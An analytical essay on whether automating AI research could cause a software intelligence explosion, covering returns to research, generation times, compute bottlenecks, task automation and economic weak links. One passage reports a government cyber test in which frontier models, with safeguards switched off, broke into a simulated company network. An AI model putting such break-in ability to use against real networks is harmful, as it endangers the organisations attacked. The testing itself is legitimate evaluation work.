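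That is absurd, because a single experiment can take much longer than 20 minutes, and some ideas only occur to people who have seen the results of earlier experiments. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative equation by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the current level of software limits how much extra researchers can help at a given time. It avoids the absurd result but is harder to estimate. Chan and colleagues' own calculation also avoids that result by starting from today's pace, which leaves out the initial jump.

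This jump is a one-off speedup, and it could be very large even if r is below 1. Each doubling would then take longer than the last, but the first might take a few weeks instead of several months. An estimate of r therefore isn't enough to predict how disruptive the first year after full automation would be.

### Faster than exponential, but with no asymptote

When r is above 1 in Jones's equation, each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time of the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. In the table's example with r = 1.89, that period would be about 16 months, and with r = 1.26 it would be about 34 months. On a chart, efficiency would approach a vertical line, or vertical asymptote, at the end of that period.

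Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely efficient. He accepts that such a curve could describe a long stretch of real progress before some limit stopped it. But he objects that models like this one lead people to treat any growth faster than exponential as growth towards an asymptote.

He writes the equation as

dA/dt = k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

and uses the letter r for the exponent p. Since this is not the returns to research, it is clearer to call p the growth exponent. The growth exponent and the returns to research are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but their values differ. With λ = 1, returns of 1.89 correspond to a growth exponent of 1.47.

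In this equation, growth is either exponential or slower, or else it has an asymptote. Ord shows that other equations allow something in between, for example

dA/dt = A × log A

Here each doubling takes less time than the last, but the times don't shrink by a constant fraction. For example, the first doubling might take 12 months, the second 6, the third 4, the fourth 3, and the nth 12/n. The first ten would then take 35 months, the first hundred 62 and the first thousand 90. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the total time has no upper limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many doublings would have happened. If the times instead halved with each doubling, to 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, all the doublings together would take only 24 months.

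Ord suggests that in-between growth could occur if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number rose, perhaps by borrowing ideas from the others. He admits this is a narrow possibility, because a little duplication of effort would prevent it. In-between growth becomes much more likely once the model includes the time it takes to turn an improvement into a better AI researcher.

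### Generation time

In Jones's equation, the AI workforce grows the instant efficiency improves. In practice, improvements come in rounds. An AI system finds a better training method, the company uses it to train a successor, and only then can the successor start looking for the next improvement. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

If the generation time never falls below some minimum, growth can't have an asymptote, however large the gains are. Suppose the minimum is three months and each round squares efficiency, which is a very generous assumption. Starting from 2, efficiency goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 within a year. But only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so efficiency is still finite on that date.

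An asymptote occurs only if generations shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Computer speed would become infinite after four years.

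If generation times shrink quickly enough, the size of each gain hardly matters. Adding the same fixed amount in every generation would produce an asymptote, and so would shrinking gains, as long as their total grows without limit.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can approach zero. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Improvements to pretraining take months, and new ways of manufacturing chips can take decades.

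He therefore expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to go through several phases. At first, people set the pace. As AI takes over their work, the generation time falls and growth is faster than exponential. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and eventually levels off as improvements run out. For example, if each round doubles efficiency and the generation time falls from 12 months to one, growth rises from twofold to 4,096-fold a year.

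As this example shows, the lack of an asymptote is little comfort. Ord makes the same point about one-off speedups. If AI research became ten times as fast and never accelerated again, a decade of progress at the old pace would take only a year.

Ord's analysis also implies that measurements of r have limited value. A high r today is weak evidence that r will stay high, and Chan and colleagues note that it must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Growth of 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months would be faster than exponential, but continuing that pattern would never lead to an asymptote. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

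### Can AI improve without retraining?

In the table's example with r = 1.26, the fourth doubling of efficiency takes less time than a three-month training run. From then on, a company that had to train a new model for every improvement would often finish training too late to use one doubling to speed up the next.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that companies can use some of their gains to shorten training. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model with half the compute, in about half the time. Forethought's best guess is that software has to double in efficiency about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast, which corresponds to an r of 1.25 if λ is 1. A sixth doubling, spent entirely on shorter training, would also halve the length of a training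 run, so the whole cycle would be twice as fast after six doublings instead of five.

By this reasoning, retraining slows the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. The effect is larger when progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. With r = 1.26, each doubling would take about 11% less time than the last, compared with 13% without retraining. With r = 1.89, each would take about 20% less time, compared with 28%.

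This assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as software progress speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden change, in which AI takes over all research when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. If improvements took effect instantly, efficiency went to infinity in about five months. With continual retraining, this took 16 months if the first run lasted 100 days and 10 months if it lasted 30 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than 10 months is unlikely unless training runs become shorter beforehand or AI can improve a lot without retraining.

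Neither calculation fully answers Ord's objection, because both let training runs get shorter without limit, while Ord expects them to reach a minimum length. Until then, Forethought's argument holds, and a fall from three months to a few days would allow a great deal of acceleration.

Companies can also keep improving an existing model. Chan and colleagues mention repeated rounds of extra training after pretraining, and Forethought adds better prompts and tools, as well as software that runs the same model more cheaply. The reply is strongest for this software, because running a model more cheaply enlarges the AI workforce almost at once, as Jones's equation assumes.

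It is weaker for improvements that make a model better at research, since nobody knows how far a model can improve without new pretraining. Chan and colleagues say we lack direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress. A company could produce some by using the same pretrained model for a year, improving everything else, and recording whether the model kept getting better at research or its improvement slowed after the first few months.

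### More researchers or better ones

Ord's last objection is that these models describe growth in the number of AI researchers that a company can run on its chips, which he calls an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. Tadepalli similarly points out that, in Jones's equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

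Ord thinks the simple model may still give a lower bound. Companies can use AI research to make their models more intelligent as well as more efficient, and would presumably choose whichever helped more. If extra copies alone are enough for acceleration, more intelligent models should add to it. But the bound holds only if the copies can do all of the research.

Chan and colleagues try to include better models in the same equation. They treat a gain in training efficiency as a way to train a more capable model with the same compute, and assume that the model's value as a researcher rises in proportion to the gain, though they call this assumption questionable. If one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, the value of a more capable model could rise much faster. Ho and Whitfill add that intelligence, if it could be measured, may have grown much more slowly than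 efficiency, which would lower r.

The choice of measure can create an asymptote even when nothing dramatic happens. Suppose a model's success rate on a set of tasks rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. The average number of tasks per failure goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and becomes infinite at 100%. Ord says METR's time horizon behaves similarly. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR uses, but the model could still be poor at learning from experience or coming up with original ideas.

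Efficiency could also grow enormously without improving every ability. Ord points out that unlimited compute might not help current kinds of models in fields where their attempts can't be scored automatically. A company could then run billions of excellent AI programmers and still have no AI that could identify which research programme to pursue.

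## Hard-to-automate tasks and limited compute

A company with billions of AI programmers but no AI that can choose a research programme has to wait for people to choose one. How much the programmers speed up research depends on how far extra programming can make up for this delay. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another.

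If σ is 0, research is like assembling bicycles, where extra wheels are useless without extra frames. If σ is between 0 and 1, a surplus of one input helps, but only up to a limit. For example, researchers with unlimited programming help could have agents build five versions of every idea. They would get more from each idea they chose, but they would still have to choose the ideas. If σ is above 1, enough of one input can replace the other, and the limit disappears.

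### The ceiling on partly automated research

Suppose AI does a share *a* of research tasks, weighted by the time people used to spend on them, and people do the rest. Let x be the amount of work that goes into a task, with x = 1 for every task before automation. Total research output is then

R = [average of x^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. Now assume that AI's work is free and unlimited. On the automated tasks x is infinite, so x^ρ is zero and they add nothing to the average. The people who used to do everything now concentrate on the remaining 1 − a of the tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1 − a) times as much work as before. This gives

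R = [(1 − a) × (1/(1 − a))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

This is the most research the company can do, as a multiple of what its people could do alone.

| Automated share | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 134,000 |

With σ = 0, the formula is Amdahl's law. If 90% of tasks are automated, people can give the remaining tasks ten times as much attention, and research speeds up tenfold. With σ = 0.61, the abundance of AI work on the automated tasks multiplies that speedup by another 37.

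At today's level of automation, the ceiling is low for any of these values. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work in August 2026. Even if that work had needed no people, the ceiling would have been 1.35 with σ = 0 and about 2.2 with σ = 0.61. The real speedup could be larger, however, because the formula ignores AI's help with tasks that people still lead.

### Why efficiency and the automated share must both grow

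Every AI agent needs chips to run. Tadepalli built a model of AI research in which the AI workforce is limited to the company's chips multiplied by their efficiency. With an automated share of 90% and σ = 0.61, an AI workforce 100 times as large as the human one raises research output about 68-fold, and one 1,000 times as large raises it about 210-fold. As the AI workforce grows further, the increase approaches 370-fold but never exceeds it.

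Limited compute also caps the gain from automating a larger share of tasks. If a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for the equivalent of 9,000 more, it can do at most ten times as much research as its people could alone. As AI learns to do more tasks, the company has to spread the same 9,000 AI workers over more of them.

A software-driven intelligence explosion therefore needs both to grow quickly. Tadepalli expresses this as two ratios:

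- Efficiency returns are the returns to research, r, measured by the cost of running AI.
- Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

Progress keeps accelerating only if both ratios are above 1, and in the long run the smaller one determines how strongly it accelerates. If efficiency returns are high but capability returns are below 1, the company has more and more AI workers but is still limited by the same few people. If capability returns are high but efficiency returns are below 1, AI can do nearly everything, but there are too few AI workers to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

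In this model, the share of research left to people shrinks but never reaches zero. With σ = 0.61, each halving of that share raises the ceiling 5.9-fold, so an explosion can happen without full automation as long as the share shrinks fast enough. Chan and colleagues cite a similar result from a model that includes hardware progress, but add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will hold back the rest.

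### Estimating the two ratios

Tadepalli needed to know how quickly the automated share is growing, but no complete public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. He used task length instead. In his model, an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. If researchers know how working hours are split between short and long tasks, they can calculate how much the automated share grows as the horizon lengthens.

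He assumed that task lengths above four hours follow a Pareto distribution, meaning the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). He estimated k at 1.31 from 96 METR tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates 1 − 2^(−1.31) ≈ 60% of the remaining work. If people still did half the work when the horizon was 8 hours, they would do about 20% at 16 hours and 8% at 32.

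METR's data since 2023 show the time horizon doubling every 131 days. Part of that growth came from training with more compute, which would not be available in an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and counts only that part.

With growth rates on a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 a year means doubling every year, the ratios are

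efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

Here 0.92 is the growth rate of efficiency, 1.93 of the time horizon, and 0.86 of research staff. (The second result uses unrounded inputs.) Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, only slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to keep up the pace. It also raises the ceiling about 11-fold, so the automated share has a much larger margin.

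All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn at random from a plausible range for each.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both ratios above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Efficiency returns were the smaller ratio in 80% of simulations, so efficiency is usually the tighter limit. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in none of those with the slowest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

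### Why 49% is not the chance of an explosion

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. He chose the ranges to cover the published estimates, and a different choice would give a different percentage without any new evidence. For example, he combined four estimates of efficiency growth and gave one of them half the weight. With equal weights, efficiency returns would exceed 1 in roughly 42% of simulations instead of 56%, and explosions would be correspondingly rarer.

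The simulations also assume that the model's structure is correct. The model doesn't include experiments, so the simulations can't account for a possible shortage of compute to run them. They assume, too, that each gain in technology keeps having the same proportional effect on efficiency and on people's share of the work, however advanced AI becomes.

The next table recalculates the two ratios after changing some of the inputs.

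| Change | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| k = 0.52 | 1.07 | 1.37 |
| σ = 0 | 1.07 | 1.35 |
| k = 0.52 and σ = 0 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Research input includes compute for experiments | 0.80 | 2.58 |
| Efficiency growth from AI prices only | 1.36 | 3.45 |
| Only efficiency gains that don't depend on scale | 0.10 | 3.45 |

The value of k depends heavily on a few tasks. Only 15 of the 96 took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli fitted the distribution to tasks longer than one hour instead of four, k fell from 1.31 to 0.52, so each doubling of the horizon would automate only 30% of the remaining work.

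The value of σ has even less direct support, because nobody has measured how well research tasks substitute for one another. Tadepalli took 0.61 from a model of the whole economy, and similar models use 0.5 and 0.67. Even so, capability returns fall below 1 only if both k and σ are at the bottom of their ranges, though efficiency returns don't have this margin.

In Tadepalli's model, a cap that lowered efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out an explosion, however fast the automated share grew. He therefore suggests that governments wishing to slow AI progress could prioritize slowing efficiency gains. But estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, so a government could not rely on a 6% cut.

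### Price and efficiency

Tadepalli's main estimate of efficiency growth comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware and looking only at open-weight models, where competition keeps profit margins low, the paper attributed about a threefold yearly gain to better software. Tadepalli combined this with three slower estimates to get about 2.5-fold a year. Two of those estimates came from training language and vision models, and the third excludes gains that depend on scale.

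A newer estimate is much higher. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games had fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

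If software alone had caused a 13-fold yearly fall in prices, efficiency returns would be about 3 (2.56/0.86), and efficiency would no longer be the obvious weak point. But prices can fall without efficiency improving. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. When that premium disappears, customers pay less, but the company that built the AI doesn't get any more AI researchers.

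Companies also lower running costs by training a small model for much longer than usual, or by training it to imitate a larger one, so that it reaches the old score with less compute per answer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. The extra training is worthwhile for a company with billions of questions to answer and a growing supply of chips. With a fixed supply, it would take chips away from experiments and research agents.

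Better chips also lower the price, and they may have helped more than the usual correction allows. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so chips could run about 1.8 times as many agents per unit of computing power. This measure includes memory and communication between chips. An analyst who corrected only for the price of arithmetic would miss these and credit some hardware progress to software.

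Other ways of measuring price give much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that, after adjusting for quality, prices fell by about half each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens. Roodman and Bye already include those extra tokens, since they measure the cost of a whole answer. But they track the cheapest model that reaches each score, and a company doing AI research may need its best model.

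Zhu also found that removing benchmarks that models might have seen in training left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but shifted the estimated yearly price change by 0.49 on the logarithmic scale, compared with a total of 0.73. A benchmark can therefore be good enough to rank models but not to measure how fast they are getting cheaper.

None of this shows that efficiency growth is too slow for an explosion. Efficiency returns would exceed 1 if software made AI about 2.4 times as efficient each year, which is just over a third of the 13-fold fall on a logarithmic scale. A company could measure efficiency growth directly by giving each new model the same research tasks on the same chips and recording the chip-hours used per success.

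### Does task length capture research taste?

The latest time horizons allow a rough check on Tadepalli's other ratio. Tasks longer than four hours made up 74% of the working hours in his METR sample. With k = 1.31, tasks longer than 40 hours would make up only about 4%. METR estimates GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a work week, so the formula implies that AI can already do about 96% of AI research. But Anthropic's index put the share of work that Claude led at 26% in August.

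Some of that gap comes from the definition of a time horizon, since a model with a 40-hour horizon still fails half of the 40-hour tasks. Tadepalli also uses only the rate at which people's share of the work shrinks, which could be right even if the share itself is wrong. But such a large gap suggests that something other than task length keeps people doing much of the work.

Research taste is probably hard to automate. A research leader may take ten minutes to decide which of two projects to cancel, while an engineer takes two weeks to move a program to a new kind of chip. The engineering is easier to automate, even though it takes much longer, because the engineer can test whether the program works, but nobody may ever learn whether the canceled project would have done better.

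METR's tasks include little of this kind of work. METR scores each task on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals. The average task has 3.2 of them, and none has more than eight. The tasks also have automatic scoring. They can show the distribution of times people need for well-defined work, but not how much of AI research is well defined.

Suppose that choosing research directions takes 5% of researchers' time and AI never learns to do it, however long its time horizon becomes. The automated share then stops at 95%, and the ceiling stops rising. In Tadepalli's model, this makes self-sustaining acceleration impossible, which rules out an explosion in the technical sense. But an enormous one-off speedup may still be possible, because the ceiling would be 20 times the human-only level with σ = 0 and about 2,200 times with σ = 0.61.

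Tadepalli's model could also understate the effect of research taste. If AI became better than the best people at choosing experiments, he would count this only as a gain in efficiency on that task. In his model, one excellent piece of work is equal to a larger number of adequate ones within the same task. This is reasonable for routine code, but it is hard to see how a hundred mediocre research plans could add up to a brilliant one. He acknowledges that his model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

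### Compute for experiments

Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, instead assumed that AI can do everything a human researcher can, and asked whether research would then run short of compute for experiments. Their σ measures how well researchers, human or AI, can make up for a shortage of that compute.

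If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible if returns to research exceed 1, the same condition as when experiments are no obstacle. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed team of people could then produce an explosion without any AI.

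Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies' use of compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to staff. If a 1% fall in this relative price leads companies to use 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. The data combined estimates of headcount, wages, chip rental prices and training compute into 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

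Their first calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which implies that researchers can readily make up for scarce compute. The second used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, instead of total compute, and gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

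A simplified example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose a company's staff and wages stay the same while the price of compute falls by a factor of ten, and the company responds by using 100 times as much compute. Compute per employee has risen 100-fold after a tenfold change in relative price, so σ is log 100 / log 10 = 2.

Suppose the company's largest training run also uses 100 times as much compute as before. Compute is a tenth of its old price, so an experiment of that size costs ten times as much as the largest one used to. The company can run as many of these experiments as it could before. Their price has risen tenfold relative to wages, but the number per employee hasn't changed, so σ is 0.

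The data are too limited to show which calculation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much compute most companies spent on research. They took a ratio from one report, which put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at a third of its training compute, and applied it to every company and year. They therefore assumed that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

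They offer one argument against the first estimate, but it relies on a test that is weak here. If total compute were the right input, they reason, the result should not have changed when they took the size of training runs into account, but it changed completely. Since they calculated research compute from training compute, adding training compute to the analysis was bound to absorb most of the variation in research compute.

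The record also comes from companies whose compute was growing rapidly and still is. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and its spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. No leading company has yet shown how it would do research with a fixed supply of compute.

### Can researchers get by with fewer experiments?

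Better research taste can make up for a large shortage of compute, but only up to a limit. If one experiment in 20 leads to a useful improvement, a team with perfect judgement would find at most 20 times as many improvements with the same chips. To progress faster than that, it would also have to find larger improvements or run experiments that use less compute.

A company can also move chips from agents to experiments as its agents become more efficient. If agents and experiments each use half the company's chips and the agents' efficiency doubles, the company can run the same AI workforce on a quarter of its chips and use the rest to run 1.5 times as many experiments. But even if the agents needed no chips, the number of experiments would only double.

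Some improvements need very little experimental compute. For example, an agent that rewrites a kernel can check within minutes whether the new version is faster and gives the right answers. Chan and colleagues list such work, along with methods that rely less on compute, as ways around a compute shortage. Kernel improvements could matter a lot for Tadepalli's efficiency returns, because faster software for running models directly enlarges the AI workforce. But a company can speed up the same calculation only so far before it needs a different kind of model, and testing a new kind of model usually requires training it.

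### Do small experiments predict large training runs?

Companies already avoid most large experiments by training small models and extrapolating. Suppose a company is comparing two designs. In a tiny training run, design A has an error of 3.0 and design B has an error of 3.2. With every tenfold increase in compute, A's error falls by 5% and B's falls by 8%. The two designs have about the same error at 100 times the original compute, and at 10,000 times, B's error is about 6% lower.

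A company that tested both designs only at the smallest size would choose the wrong one. If it also tested them with ten times as much compute, it would see the gap shrink from 0.20 to 0.09 and could predict that B would perform better at large scale. Small experiments can therefore help predict gains that appear only at large scale, as long as the trends stay regular and the differences are larger than the random variation between runs.

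Chan and colleagues think it is unclear whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. There is some historical evidence that they do. Tadepalli cites research that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed 2,700-fold, and the remaining factor was only about 2.6. Testing the most important ideas of that period only in very small models would therefore have shown little of their eventual value, though the trend across several small models might have been more informative.

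Better software may reduce the compute that experiments need. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both could keep getting faster. Chan and colleagues point out that if efficiency doubles, a company can repeat its old experiments with half the compute, but its best model has now had twice as much effective training. Experiments that match the new model therefore take as much compute as the old ones did before. The gain helps only if the old, smaller experiments are still informative.

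Whitfill and Wu's model includes a number, x, for how many useful experiments a company can run with the compute of one full-sized run. If an experiment with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, x is 1,000. A high x makes research faster, but if x stays fixed, so does the supply of experiments, and a growing number of AI researchers will eventually run out of them. x can prevent a bottleneck only if it keeps rising as AI improves.

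Today's success with small experiments is weak evidence about an explosion. If AI researchers learned to extrapolate from experiments at a thousandth of full size, then a ten-thousandth, then a hundred-thousandth, compute for experiments might never hold them back. Experiments probably stop being informative below some size, though nobody has measured where, because random variation between runs makes small effects hard to detect and some abilities may not appear at all in a tiny model.

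Whitfill and Wu have since worked with seven other economists on a broader model of how AI speeds up AI research (summarised in METR, 2026). The group considers shortages of experiments, data, training compute and inference compute as reasons an acceleration might not last. It does not find overwhelming evidence for any of them and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The most uncertain part of the model is how much a more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms.

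AI companies could narrow the dispute over experiments with records they probably already have. Before each large training run, researchers choose between designs by comparing them in smaller runs. A company could retest a sample of those choices at several sizes and report the smallest size at which experiments reliably identified the better design. If that size had fallen steadily relative to the largest training runs, x would be rising and Whitfill and Wu's first estimate would look more relevant. If it had grown along with those runs, extra AI researchers would soon be competing for the same few experiments.

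## What follows when AI surpasses people in some domains only

During 2026, AI far surpassed people in mathematics and became very good at breaking into computer networks, but it remained weak at much other work. Both activities give clear feedback, because a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof and a break-in succeeds or fails. These two cases provide early evidence of how much changes elsewhere when AI masters one kind of work.

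### Mathematics and computer security

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the count does not support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

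AI's success is patchy even within mathematics. In October, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of those results were full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems the model tried.

These results have changed little outside mathematics so far. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The usual fast method takes about n log n steps for n samples, and the new one reduces the power of log n from 1 to 0.9999999999999. For a million samples, that saves less than one step in a billion.

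In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) argues that practical uses will follow once mathematicians understand AI's new ideas. But a computer can check a proof that nobody understands, and OpenAI released hundreds of papers in one day. The wider effect of AI's mathematics may therefore depend on how fast people can understand it, unless AI also becomes good at explaining and applying it.

The ability to break into networks is more directly connected to other domains. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network. Security specialists had reviewed the design, and the testers had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and the older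 GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results show what the models can do when nothing stops them, but don't measure how often they would succeed against a company whose staff were watching.

Effects outside the laboratory had begun before this test. In early November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand in a month. At that point, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a marked rise since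 September in attacks that used AI.

None of those attacks exploited a new weakness. The NCSC attributed them largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The rise therefore reflects the spread of cheaper AI and is little evidence of what criminals would do with models as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra. After AISI's test, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the risks for every organisation.

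Hacking affected other sectors within months because almost every organisation runs software with known flaws, while a new theorem affects other work only after somebody finds a use for it.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists have studied the more general question of how much total output rises when machines become extremely good at some tasks and the other tasks stay as hard as before. A 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treats AI as a form of automation. In that model, bottlenecks can hold growth back even when machines do most tasks, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds on this work and calls the tasks that hold output back "weak links".

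Suppose a group of tasks accounts for 20% of an economy's costs, and AI makes those tasks free. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, output Y follows a simple formula:

1/Y = 0.2/x₁ + 0.8/x₂

Here x₁ is the amount of work that goes into each task AI takes over, and x₂ is the amount that goes into each of the others. Both start at 1, so Y does too. When AI's work becomes unlimited, the first term disappears and output rises to 1/0.8 = 1.25.

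That is the gain before anyone changes jobs. If all the costs were wages, a fifth of the workforce would now have nothing to do. If those people move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, each task gets 1.25 times as much work as before, and output rises to 1.25/0.8 ≈ 1.56. This equals the ceiling on AI research with an automated share of 20%.

Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for the first of these gains. If the free tasks had a share *s* of costs, output is multiplied by

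(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

They apply it to software and to all the work that a remote worker with a computer could do.

| Tasks that become free | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| The example above | 20% | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| All remote work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |

With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, free and unlimited remote work would raise output by less than a fifth. That estimate leaves out the movement of workers. About two thirds of national income goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for remote work. If everyone who did remote work moved to the other jobs, those jobs would have twice as many workers. Output would then be about 1.48 times its current level instead of 1.19 times with σ at 0.3, and 2 times instead of 1.5 times with σ at 0.5. Few programmers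 could quickly become good nurses or electricians, so the real figure would probably lie in between for many years.

The best argument for a low σ comes from the history of computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it. Instead, the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3.0%. Computing became so abundant that an extra unit was worth much less.

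Ordinary computers still need people to tell them what to do, so AI could turn out differently. A more capable AI can take over tasks that were weak links, so the share *s* grows. Jones and Tonetti allow for this in a second model, where new ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

Growth in this model depends on how fast machines improve. If they improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business since 1950, growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. If the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

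The acceleration in the first version is slow because weak links hold back the economy, not because the assumptions about research are pessimistic. Under those assumptions, doubling the total research ever done makes machines better by about 1.4 doublings, which is within the range of estimates for AI software. The model also gives almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3% of the tasks forever. Growth statistics could therefore look unremarkable for decades whether or not an explosion was coming.

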